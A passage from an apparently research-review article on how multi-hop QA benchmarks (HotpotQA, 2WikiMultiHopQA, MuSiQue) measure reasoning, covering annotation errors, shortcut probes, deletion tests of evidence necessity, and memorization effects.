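| MuSiQue | 2,412 | 342 (14.2%) |

One flagged question asks where the composer of the film *The Private Lives of Elizabeth and Essex* died. The gold answer is Hollywood, but the passages say only that the composer, Erich Wolfgang Korngold, died in 1957. Another asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The gold answer is Lebanon, although the passage describes the director, Mai Masri, as Palestinian.

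The percentages are not exact error rates. Kwon and colleagues also found that the procedure had wrongly flagged some valid questions, including one whose passages clearly lead from an editor to a newspaper group to the city of Karachi. The procedure also misses cases where an annotator marked the wrong sentences in the right passage, because it checks only whole passages.

An earlier hand check of 2WikiMultiHopQA gives a similar figure. Ho and colleagues looked at 100 training questions and found eight in which the text did not match the triple. Their program had selected supporting sentences by taking the first sentence in an article that mentioned the triple's second entity. One triple lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the selected sentence mentions only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation.

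A much higher figure for MuSiQue is less convincing. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a language model to judge 6,401 reasoning steps. In 27.3% of them, the system had retrieved the gold passage but the judge could not find the necessary fact in it. If the passages lacked those facts, the faults would have to be heavily concentrated in a few questions to fit the 14.2% that Kwon and colleagues flagged. It seems more likely that the judge often missed facts that were there.

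These errors can make scores too high as well as too low. A system that has memorized that Korngold died in Hollywood and selects the gold sentences gets full marks for both its answer and its support, even though none of those sentences mentions where he died. On the *3000 Nights* question, a system that reads the passage correctly and answers "Palestinian" gets an answer F1 of 0, and therefore a joint F1 of 0.

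Small differences in support F1 are the least trustworthy. *Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the support F1 of eight HotpotQA systems, six of which score between 87.63 and 89.09. If one of these six replaced one of two gold sentences with an equally good sentence on 3% of the questions, it would lose half the credit on each of those questions, or 1.5 points overall, which is about the full range of the six scores. The gap of roughly 20 points between these systems and HotpotQA's original baseline is much harder to attribute to faulty annotations. Some of that improvement may still come from learning which sentences HotpotQA's workers tended to mark, because the systems could train on the same workers' choices.

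### Building a better standard

The most direct remedy is to record more than one gold explanation and score a system against whichever fits best, as R4C does. This works reasonably well for short explanations. Jansen and colleagues describe eQASC, a dataset built by generating ten possible two-fact explanations for each question and asking crowd workers which were valid. The workers accepted 26%, an average of 2.6 per question. But the number of valid explanations grows quickly with length. If each fact in a six-fact explanation had one acceptable substitute, there would be 2⁶ = 64 valid versions.

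Annotators can judge each piece of evidence separately instead of listing whole explanations. *RIVO* (2026) takes this approach for difficult search questions. Its annotators label a document as positive if it is enough to support at least one clue in the question, and as gold if it is enough to derive or verify the final answer. Any number of documents can qualify. The researchers also remove every verified document from the pool of distractors, so that a system does not lose credit for choosing one. The two labels allow the search for intermediate evidence to be scored separately from the search for the answer, which HotpotQA's single list of supporting facts does not allow.

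Another option is to settle disagreements after systems have produced their outputs. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) did this for gold answers after an error analysis found that some had no proper evidence and that some correct model answers were missing from the list. The paper sorted the answers into matches, non-matches and debatable cases, and left the debatable ones out of the scoring. Evaluators could do the same for supporting facts, and dropping the debatable cases seems fairer than forcing annotators to agree on how much detail an explanation needs.

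Careful adjudication can reduce the error rate. After an earlier round of adjudication, Tao and colleagues had two people check 100 of the 790 questions they had adapted from MuSiQue. The checkers saw the written evidence but no model outputs, and they agreed on 95. After a third person settled the other five, only two of the 100 questions had faulty evidence. HotpotQA's development set is more than nine times as large as the full set of 790, so checking it with the same care would take much more work.

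However, judgements collected this way go out of date. Even after the teachers had rated 126,000 facts, Jansen and colleagues needed another 327 relevance judgements for the 150 explanations in their manual comparison, because the models had used facts that no one had rated. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) points out that measuring the effect of missing labels requires a dataset in which annotators have marked all the relevant evidence. HotpotQA has no such annotation, so no one can say exactly how many points of support F1 a system loses for selecting good evidence that the annotator left out.

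The remaining option is to test whether the selected evidence entails the answer, instead of comparing explanations with a gold list. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 of the Mother Love Bone example would pass, despite their support F1 of 0.75. The evidence in the Ghanzi example would fail, because neither sentence gives the size of the Kalahari. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) applies a similar test to systems that search for passages and write answers from them. Human judges and the language model GPT-4o used a three-level scale to grade how well a cited passage supported a sentence in the answer.

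Multi-hop questions need a modified version, because GPT-4o saw one passage at a time. The sentence that gives the Kalahari's area does not show that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari, so a judge would have to see all the selected sentences together. The judge would also have to ignore what it already knows. One question that Kwon and colleagues flagged asks which film won Lauren Bacall's spouse an Oscar, and its passages never say that Bacall was married to Humphrey Bogart. A person or a language model could easily fill in the marriage from memory without noticing.

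An entailment test alone would also reward a system for selecting all ten paragraphs, since they usually contain enough to establish the answer, so it needs a second score that penalizes unnecessary sentences. Support precision treats a sentence as unnecessary if it is not on the gold list. A judge could instead remove one sentence at a time and check whether the rest still establish the answer. Together, the two checks would credit good evidence that no annotator had marked, although a system could pass both without having used that evidence to find its answer.

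## Can a system find the right answer and facts without connecting them?

A multi-hop question is supposed to make a system use one fact to find another. To answer the Mother Love Bone question as intended, a system has to learn that the singer was Andrew Wood and then look for Wood's earlier band. In 2019, three studies found that many HotpotQA questions do not require this step.

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

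Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that uses BERT, an early language model, to process each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The system's answer F1 in the distractor setting was 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best leaderboard entry listed in the paper.

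One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. A system is meant to learn from a paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in a paragraph about bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can go straight to that paragraph. Often it does not need the whole question either. When Min and colleagues kept only five words, starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.13.

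People can take the same shortcuts. Graduate students scored an F1 of 87.37 on 200 bridge questions when they saw all ten paragraphs. Others, who saw the paragraph containing the answer but not the other gold paragraph, still scored 82.06. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed multi-hop reasoning. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, 26 included conditions that a reader could ignore, 8 were single-hop questions, and 4 had faulty annotations. Shortcuts worked less well on comparison questions, and the system scored close to chance on those that clearly required two facts.

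In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) had a system score each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% is a generous estimate of how many questions such a system could answer. For example, one question asks where the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to has its head office. The sentence with the answer says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. It shares so many words with the question that a system can find it without knowing how the family and the group are related.

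These results show that shortcuts exist, but not that ordinary systems take them. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested whether they do by adding misleading documents. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization. The answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", is in the paragraph about his father, Peter Schmeichel, which is the only one that mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992. The researchers copied that paragraph, changing the name to an unrelated one and the honour to "World's Best Defender". The original answer is still correct, but a system now has to know who the father is to choose it.

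Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts of this kind in 26 of 50 bridge questions. Adding the misleading documents lowered the exact match score of a system like HotpotQA's original baseline from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the new answer overlapped one of the added documents. The score of a version also trained to select supporting facts fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. Training on supporting facts therefore seems to reduce reliance on shortcuts, which gives some hope that a system with a high support F1 has connected the facts it selects.

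### The DiRe probe

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defines disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, as reaching the right output by handling the supporting facts separately, without using any of them to select or interpret another. The paper's probe estimates how much of a system's score could come from such reasoning.

Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact says that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other says that India became independent in 1947. A good system uses the year in one fact to find the other. But if the context contains only one fact about the Cold War and only one about a country's independence, a system can find both without comparing the years. The probe detects this as follows:

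1. Split the supporting facts into two parts. Here the only possible split puts the Cold War fact in one part and the India fact in the other.
2. Remove the Cold War fact from the context and run the system. If it is just looking for a country that became independent, it answers "India" and selects the India fact.
3. Restore the Cold War fact, remove the India fact, and run the system again. It selects the Cold War fact and perhaps gives a wrong answer with low confidence.
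4. Combine the two outputs by taking the more confident answer and all the supporting facts selected in either run.
5. Score the combined output against the gold annotations.

In this case the combined output is perfect, even though the system never had both facts in front of it.

In symbols, let *C* be the context and *F* the set of supporting facts, split into two non-empty parts *F*₁ and *F*₂ with no fact in common. Given *C* without *F*₂, the system returns an answer *a*₁ with confidence *s*(*a*₁) and a set of facts *G*₁. Given *C* without *F*₁, it returns *a*₂, *s*(*a*₂) and *G*₂. The system meets the DiRe condition:

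- for answers, if whichever of *a*₁ and *a*₂ has the higher confidence is the gold answer
- for supporting facts, if *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ = *F*

A question with *n* supporting facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, so three facts give three splits and four give seven. The condition holds if any one split works. Checking every split matters because a system might connect two of three facts and find the third independently, which only the split that isolates the third fact would reveal.

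To allow for partial credit, the probe uses an ordinary measure such as answer F1. Let *m*(*q*) be the system's score on question *q* with the full context, and *p*(*q*) its best combined score over all the splits. The part of the system's score that it could earn by disconnected reasoning is then:

- DiRe(system) = average over all questions of min(*m*(*q*), *p*(*q*))

Suppose a system scores 0.8 on a question with the full context and 0.5 on the probe. The formula takes the minimum, 0.5, as the score from disconnected reasoning, and Trivedi and colleagues credit the remaining 0.3 to connecting facts. A question that the system can answer only in the probe therefore adds nothing to its DiRe score.

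### What the probe found

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet-Base, a 2019 language model they had trained on HotpotQA. They removed whole gold paragraphs because they considered the sentence annotations too noisy. XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted what it could earn by disconnected reasoning. Roughly the same number of points remained for their version of the original HotpotQA baseline, whose answer F1 was 60.2.

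The joint score, which measures answers and supporting paragraphs together, was also a poor guide to progress in connecting facts. XLNet scored 14 points higher than the baseline, but the part credited to connecting facts was only three points higher. Both systems are long out of date, so these figures describe early progress on HotpotQA, not the abilities of current models.

The researchers checked that the unfamiliar contexts were not distorting the results. They ran the probe without further training and again after training the systems on 1% and 5% of its examples, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on HotpotQA.

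That last check shows that the probe detects systems that cannot connect facts, but not that it correctly identifies systems that can. A system might use both facts when it has them and guess well when one is missing. The students in Min and colleagues' study scored only about five points lower without one of the gold paragraphs, but this does not mean that the students who had all ten paragraphs ignored the connections between them. XLNet may therefore have connected facts on more questions than the 17.5 points suggest, although the other 54.4 points provide no evidence that it did.

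The probe can also measure how far a dataset allows disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the probe's incomplete contexts so that it could learn any available shortcuts. Its combined outputs had an F1 of 59.8 for answers, 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. XLNet trained and tested in the ordinary way had a sentence F1 of 83.9, only about eight points higher. Correct supporting facts therefore don't prove that a system used one of them to find another.

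### Recognizing incomplete evidence

A system that handles each fact separately should not notice when one goes missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to turn HotpotQA into a harder test, which they call the contrastive support sufficiency transformation. It replaces each question with three versions. For the Cold War question, these are:

- the context without the Cold War fact, which the system should label insufficient
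- the context without the India fact, which it should also label insufficient
- the context without one randomly chosen distractor, which it should label sufficient and use to answer the question

The third version omits a distractor so that the length of the context does not reveal the label. If the system gets any of the three labels wrong, it scores 0 on the question. Otherwise it receives its usual answer or support score on the complete version. A system that always predicts "sufficient", or always "insufficient", therefore scores 0 on every question.

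Suppose the context also mentions a different war that started in 1950. If the Cold War fact is removed, a system that looks for the start of a war and for a newly independent country would select the 1950 fact instead, answer "India" again and label the context sufficient. A system that compares the dates would find that 1950 does not match 1947.

With the transformation, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The transformation also worked better than adding misleading documents like those Jiang and Bansal introduced. On a joint measure of answers and supporting sentences, the score available through disconnected reasoning was 47 with the misleading documents, 36 with the transformation, and 33 with both.

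To test whether scores fell only because a system has to get three versions right instead of one, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each, and required correct outputs on all three. Exact match scores hardly changed. A distractor might also replace the missing paragraph, which would make an "insufficient" label wrong. Crowd workers checked one distractor for each of 115 questions and found only two that could do so. At that rate, about 13% of questions would have at least one substitute among their eight distractors. The researchers estimated that this would lower a person's exact match score by about six points, whereas models' scores fell by about 18 points.

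Still, 40.7 is a substantial score for a system that does not connect the facts. A system could learn to recognize each gold paragraph separately and label the context sufficient whenever it finds two. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, describe the sufficiency judgement as relatively easy, because a classifier had already reached an F1 of 96.7 on it.

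Lee and colleagues instead used incomplete evidence to train their system not to be confident when a passage contained the sentence with the answer but not the rest of the evidence. They also made a challenge set by removing every HotpotQA question that a model could answer from one paragraph. Their system had an answer F1 of 68.08 on the original questions and 41.69 on the challenge set, compared with 62.01 and 30.07 for a baseline that also read pairs of paragraphs. The larger gain on the challenge set suggests that the training did more than improve the system's use of shortcuts.

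### Limits of the probe

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that disconnected reasoning is only one kind of bad reasoning. A system that needs both facts may still combine them in a way that makes no sense. For example, it could choose India because the two sentences have similar wording, and the probe would count this as connecting the facts.

The probe can also penalize good reasoning. If a system remembers that the Cold War started in 1947, it can use that date to select India even after the Cold War fact is removed from the context. The probe counts this as disconnected reasoning, although the system connected a remembered fact to one in the context. The researchers expect the sufficiency transformation to reduce this problem, because a system that connects facts should be better at detecting that one is missing. But the system would also have to ignore what it remembers when it judges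 the context. This is a greater concern in deletion tests on current language models, which remember far more than XLNet did.

### How MuSiQue filters out shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to make disconnected reasoning difficult from the start, rather than repairing an existing benchmark. In their simple model, a system gets each step of a question right with probability *p* if it has the answer to the previous step, and can get the last step right with probability *r* without that answer. If the steps are independent, working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, this works better than skipping to the last step for two-step questions (0.81) but worse for four-step questions (0.66). A good benchmark therefore needs *r* to be lower than *p*ᵏ.

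The researchers began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets that use Wikipedia. They joined two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together the questions become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Longer questions join more of these pairs, and crowd workers wrote the final wording.

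The most important step was to discard pairs that a system could answer without making the connection. Let *M* be a strong question-answering model, *C* the context, and *q*ᵢ a step with answer *a*ᵢ. A question meets what the researchers call the MuSiQue condition if:

- *M*(*q*ᵢ with *a*ⱼ hidden, *C*) ≠ *a*ᵢ whenever step *i* depends on the answer to step *j*
- *M*(*q*ᵢ, no context) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every step

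The first requirement excludes questions that do not need the earlier answer, and the second excludes questions a model can answer from memory or from the wording alone. One HotpotQA question that fails the first requirement asks which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The context mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a system can name the book without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut.

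The researchers tested only the first question of each pair without its context, and they set thresholds that allowed some partly correct answers. They kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the questions meant to depend on them. Most pairs that looked like multi-hop questions therefore did not work as multi-hop questions for a model.

The distractors are paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions in the collection, so the gold paragraphs do not stand out as a different kind of text. No single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph appears in both the training and test sets.

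To see which measures mattered, Trivedi and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested a system that answers from a single paragraph:

| Version of MuSiQue | Answer F1 from one paragraph |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 32.0 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 |
| No filter for disconnected questions | 59.2 |
| Random split into training and test questions | 85.1 |

The comparison without the filter is not exact, because a program wrote those questions, but the effects are large enough that each measure almost certainly helped. The random split made the largest difference, which suggests that a system can gain even more from seeing parts of the test questions in training than from weak distractors.

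The researchers then compared MuSiQue with the two older benchmarks. They trained on about 20,000 questions from each and measured support by paragraph, not by sentence. The two DiRe rows give the scores of a system trained on the probe, which was stronger than the XLNet model in the 2020 study:

| Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer F1 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
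| Answer F1 from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe answer F1 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| DiRe support F1 | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Support F1 without the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is especially strong evidence against using support F1 to measure reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a system could identify nearly all the supporting paragraphs without seeing the question. Ho and colleagues had tested their dataset with a single-hop BERT model, which scored 55.9 F1, or 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA. They concluded that many of their questions required multi-hop reasoning. The later results give less reason for confidence, particularly about the supporting facts.

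On MuSiQue, disconnected reasoning yields less than half the human answer F1, so a system would struggle to reach a high score that way. A moderate score is weaker evidence that a system connected the facts. Disconnected reasoning yields an answer F1 of 37.8, about 80% of the 47.3 that the same type of system scored with MuSiQue's full contexts. The proportion is also about 80% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the scores are 63.4 and 79.5.

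Results by number of hops also suggest that some systems were still skipping steps. A system that broke each question down and answered it step by step had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. Another system, which read everything at once, stayed at around 42 regardless of the number of hops. The simple model predicts this flat score for a system that goes straight to the last step, because *r* does not depend on *k*.

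The filter also doesn't guarantee that every remaining question needs all its steps, because whether a question meets the MuSiQue condition depends on the model used to test it. When the researchers repeated the filtering on the finished validation set, with models trained on MuSiQue's own training data, 21% of the dependent questions and 12% of the opening questions failed the condition. More could fail with a stronger model, or one that remembers more of Wikipedia.

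MuSiQue also has a stricter version that applies the sufficiency idea. Each answerable question has an unanswerable twin, whose context omits the answer to one of the steps, and a system gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. On the test set, this reduced the best system's answer F1 from 52.3 to 34.8 and the one-paragraph system's from 35.7 to 2.3. Not all evaluations use the twins. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, tests models on the 2,417 answerable development questions and scores only whether the final answer matches, so a model can get full marks on a question without showing that it would have noticed a missing fact.

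## Do current language models need the annotated evidence?

Current language models usually don't need the annotated evidence on the most widely used benchmarks. Tao and colleagues took questions that three 2026 language models had answered correctly, removed one piece of annotated evidence at a time, and asked the questions again. On HotpotQA, the models still answered correctly about five times in six.

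### Deleting one piece at a time

The researchers call their measure the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). It covers only the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. For each of these, they delete every piece of annotated evidence in turn, restoring the others, and calculate the share of deletions after which the model no longer gives the right answer. BNR is the average of these shares:

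- BNR = (1/|*I*⁺|) × Σᵢ (1/|*H*ᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ)

Here *I*⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full context, and *H*ᵢ is the set of evidence pieces for question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without piece *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model correctly says when the singer of Radiohead was born. It still gives the right date without the page that names Thom Yorke as the singer, but gives a wrong date without the page on Yorke himself. One of the two deletions changed the answer, so the question contributes 0.5. A four-hop question with one such deletion contributes 0.25. The DiRe probe also removes evidence, but it combines the model's outputs from two incomplete contexts, whereas BNR treats each deletion separately.

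A model might also fail after a deletion simply because the context has changed. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted background text of about the same length as the evidence and asked again. They audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on the three standard benchmarks and on two adversarial sets, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, which add false reasoning chains to the context. In MuSiQue, a piece of evidence was a whole gold paragraph. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was the supporting sentences from one page. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent:

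| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Removing background text made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks, so the losses in the last column come from the missing evidence. But the losses are small, and even on the adversarial sets, the models still answered correctly after more than half of the deletions. The three models had similar loss rates, between 15.6% and 17.2% on HotpotQA.

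The instructions asked for only an answer and did not mention declining. These results therefore show that models can often answer correctly without the evidence, but not that they fail to detect when it is missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave models the option to decline. They took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, replaced one key supporting fact in each context with an irrelevant one, and told 39 models to answer only from the context or say "I don't know".

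Most models answered a large share of the questions anyway. Gemma-4-31B-it answered 38.8% of them, and Qwen3.6-27B answered 41.3% without written reasoning and 79.1% with it. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes single-hop questions, 35 of the 39 models were clearly more prone to answer without enough evidence than to decline when they had enough.

Zhang and colleagues also separate right answers from wrong ones when the evidence is missing, which BNR does not do. A model raises BNR whether it declines to answer or guesses wrongly, although a user would much prefer that it decline.

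### Memory, unannotated evidence and surface cues

Tao and colleagues list three ways a model can still answer correctly after the annotated evidence is deleted. The model may have memorized the answer, the context may contain other evidence that nobody annotated, or a surface cue may point to the answer.

Of the ways a model can answer without the annotated evidence, memory is the easiest to demonstrate, because researchers can ask the questions with no context. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, exactly matched the reference answer on 29.4% of a HotpotQA sample, 23.1% of a 2WikiMultiHopQA sample and 13.1% of a MuSiQue sample. GPT-5 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue does filter out single-hop steps that a model could answer without the text, but the filtering used 2021 models.

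These scores probably understate the role of memory in a deletion test, because a model with no context has to supply every fact in the chain, while after one deletion it has to supply only the missing one. When GPT-5 rewrote search queries for *Hi-Q*, it often filled in bridge entities that the search had never found.

A model may also reach the right answer through surface cues. In an example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It saw a paragraph saying that the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County, Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County". When the researchers asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. The model had apparently matched the word "county" in the question to the county in the paragraph.

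It is harder to tell whether a model used unannotated evidence or its memory. *IRB* (2026) found that models did surprisingly well even when a search had missed the gold documents. It suggests that other documents contained either the answer or enough information to help the model deduce or recall it. Zhang and colleagues treat every correct answer given without the key fact as a sign that the model used its own knowledge. But some of those answers may have come from another passage, since a replaced fact can also appear elsewhere in the context.

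In MuSiQue, the answer normally appears in the gold paragraph for the last step. If models could not recover it from anywhere else, deleting that paragraph would always cause a failure. For the audit's 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions, those failures alone would produce a BNR of about 41%. The actual rate was 27.4%, so the models answered correctly in at least roughly a third of the cases where that paragraph was deleted. A surface cue alone cannot explain this, because the answer must still be in the text for a cue to point to it. The models must have remembered the answer or found it in another passage.

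### Replacing real names with invented ones

To rule out answers from memory, Yun and colleagues kept MuSiQue's questions but replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented one and rewrote the paragraphs to match. They then added distractor chains that branch off from the correct chain at different hops. Without context, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini-2.5-Pro both scored 0 on exact match, so neither could recall the answers. With context, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.96 on the original questions, 24.77 with invented answers, and 19.30 after the distractor chains were added.

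The first drop may be larger than the share of answers that the model had been recalling, because unfamiliar names could also make a text harder to reason about. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested this with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles and 12 questions on each. They made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers, under rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if 14 casualties were made up of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

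All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the answer from the real article. The researchers conclude that familiarity helps models reason and that simple recall is not the main cause of their errors. The second conclusion is less secure, because they also replaced the names in the questions, which left little to prompt a model to recall the original answer.

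Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found a different pattern with multi-hop questions. They wrote documents about an invented world and a matching set with real names. Without documents, models had an F1 of about 20 on the real-name questions and close to 0 on the invented-name questions. When given ten documents that included the gold ones, the models did as well or better with invented names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory was interfering with the models' reading.

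The two studies' results may differ because Tighidet and colleagues used real Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen in training, while both sets of documents in *SynthWorlds* were new. In any case, the change in accuracy after renaming is an unreliable measure of how often a model had been recalling answers. It also doesn't show which hops a model needs, because a model that cannot recall the name of an invented county can still choose the only county in the text.

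### Competing paths

Tao and colleagues therefore combined invented entities with complete alternative paths. Suppose a question asks which museum displays the manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The rebuilt context says that Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays, and that Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. Because both museums display a manuscript, a model can't answer just by finding a museum that has one. It has to use the fact about who Hale's son is.

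The construction has four main steps:

1. Replace the entities in the question, evidence and answer with invented ones, keeping the relations between them.
2. Split some of the facts in two. Instead of stating that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*, the text might say that the manuscript is entry E7 in a catalogue and that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
3. For each hop, add a path that fails the question's requirement but continues to a different answer of the same type.
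4. Insert all these sentences into the original passages, which stay in place as background, and check that no competing path leads to the correct answer.

The researchers rebuilt all 790 MuSiQue questions this way and finalized the dataset before running any deletion tests. The average BNR of the three models rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With the full context, the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% correctly. About two-thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path.

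BNR covers only correctly answered questions, so it could have risen just because the set of those questions changed. Tao and colleagues checked this by using only the questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions (482 to 599 per model), and BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points. As before, most correct answers (90% to 93%) stayed correct when background was deleted, compared with about 6% when evidence was deleted.

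The researchers tested several versions of 73 questions to see what each part contributed. A strict competing path goes wrong only at the hop it targets, while a flexible one can also go wrong at a later hop. The six earlier models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered too few questions correctly for a useful BNR.

| Version | BNR, current models | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
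|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| Rewritten evidence, no competing paths | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| Flexible paths added | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Strict paths added | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| Both kinds added | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Rewriting the evidence more than doubled BNR, but about 41 points, as before, come from deleting the paragraph for the last hop. The invented answer should appear only there, so models are almost certain to fail without it. The remaining 17 points imply that the models needed earlier evidence only about 30% of the time. Most of their correct answers without it probably came from surface cues, because they could not have remembered the invented answer and the original passages do not contain it. With both kinds of competing path, the same calculation suggests that models needed the earlier evidence about 85% of the time.

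The method also worked on FRAMES, a benchmark that links its questions to Wikipedia pages but does not annotate the hops. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt 81 of its questions, BNR rose from between 6.6% and 8.1% to about 89%. The low starting rate is hard to interpret because a language model had inferred which evidence each hop needed and may sometimes have chosen badly.

### Harder benchmarks and necessary evidence

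Accuracy is a poor substitute for a deletion test, because a benchmark's difficulty can change independently of how much models need its evidence. In the ablation, rewriting the evidence lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points but raised BNR by 35. In the audit of existing benchmarks, the models' accuracy was much lower on FalseCoTQA than on Plausible Distractors (63.8% against 87.8%), yet FalseCoTQA's BNR was also slightly lower. This second comparison is loose because the two sets contain different questions.

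The invented answers in *CRiT-QA* prevent models from answering from memory, and its distractor chains clearly make the questions harder. But Yun and colleagues did not delete individual hops, so their scores do not show how often a correct answer depended on all of them. The same limit applies to the results on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, where the average accuracy of the six earlier models fell from 57.9% to 18.2%. Tao and colleagues treat that drop only as evidence of difficulty.

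Making evidence necessary may still help distinguish between models. Tao and colleagues constructed 216 long-context questions in the style of LongBench v2, and BNR on these questions was 96.5% to 98.1% for the three audited models. In a multiple-choice format, the scores of 16 models spanned 59.2 points, compared with 13.9 on the source questions. Greater difficulty could explain some of this wider range.

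### When the test's edits reveal the answer

In some tests, such as the contrastive transformation of HotpotQA, a system must judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Researchers create the insufficient examples by changing sufficient evidence. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that systems can achieve near-perfect scores by detecting these changes.

Their basic measure is the proportion of pairs in which a system rates the complete evidence above the broken evidence, so guessing scores 0.5. On MuSiQue, a simple classifier that used only features such as length and word overlap with the question scored 0.922 when the researchers broke the chain by removing a hop. A missing passage makes the whole set look less relevant to the question, so the classifier could identify the broken evidence without following the chain.

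Replacing a name leaves fewer obvious signs, and the same classifier scored only 0.568 on evidence broken this way. But a language model may still notice that a name looks out of place. To measure this, Han and colleagues compared three versions of each set of passages. For the Radiohead question, they would be:

- Original: one passage names Thom Yorke as the singer, and another says when Thom Yorke was born.
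- Broken: the second passage now gives the birth date of someone called Martin Hale.
- Edited but intact: both passages name Martin Hale, so the chain still leads to a date.

A system that follows the chain should rate the edited version that keeps the chain intact above the one that breaks it. One simple classifier, trained on a language model's internal activations, rated the original above the broken version in 97% of pairs. But it rated the intact edited version above the broken one in only about 47% of pairs, no better than chance, so it had apparently learned to recognize edits.

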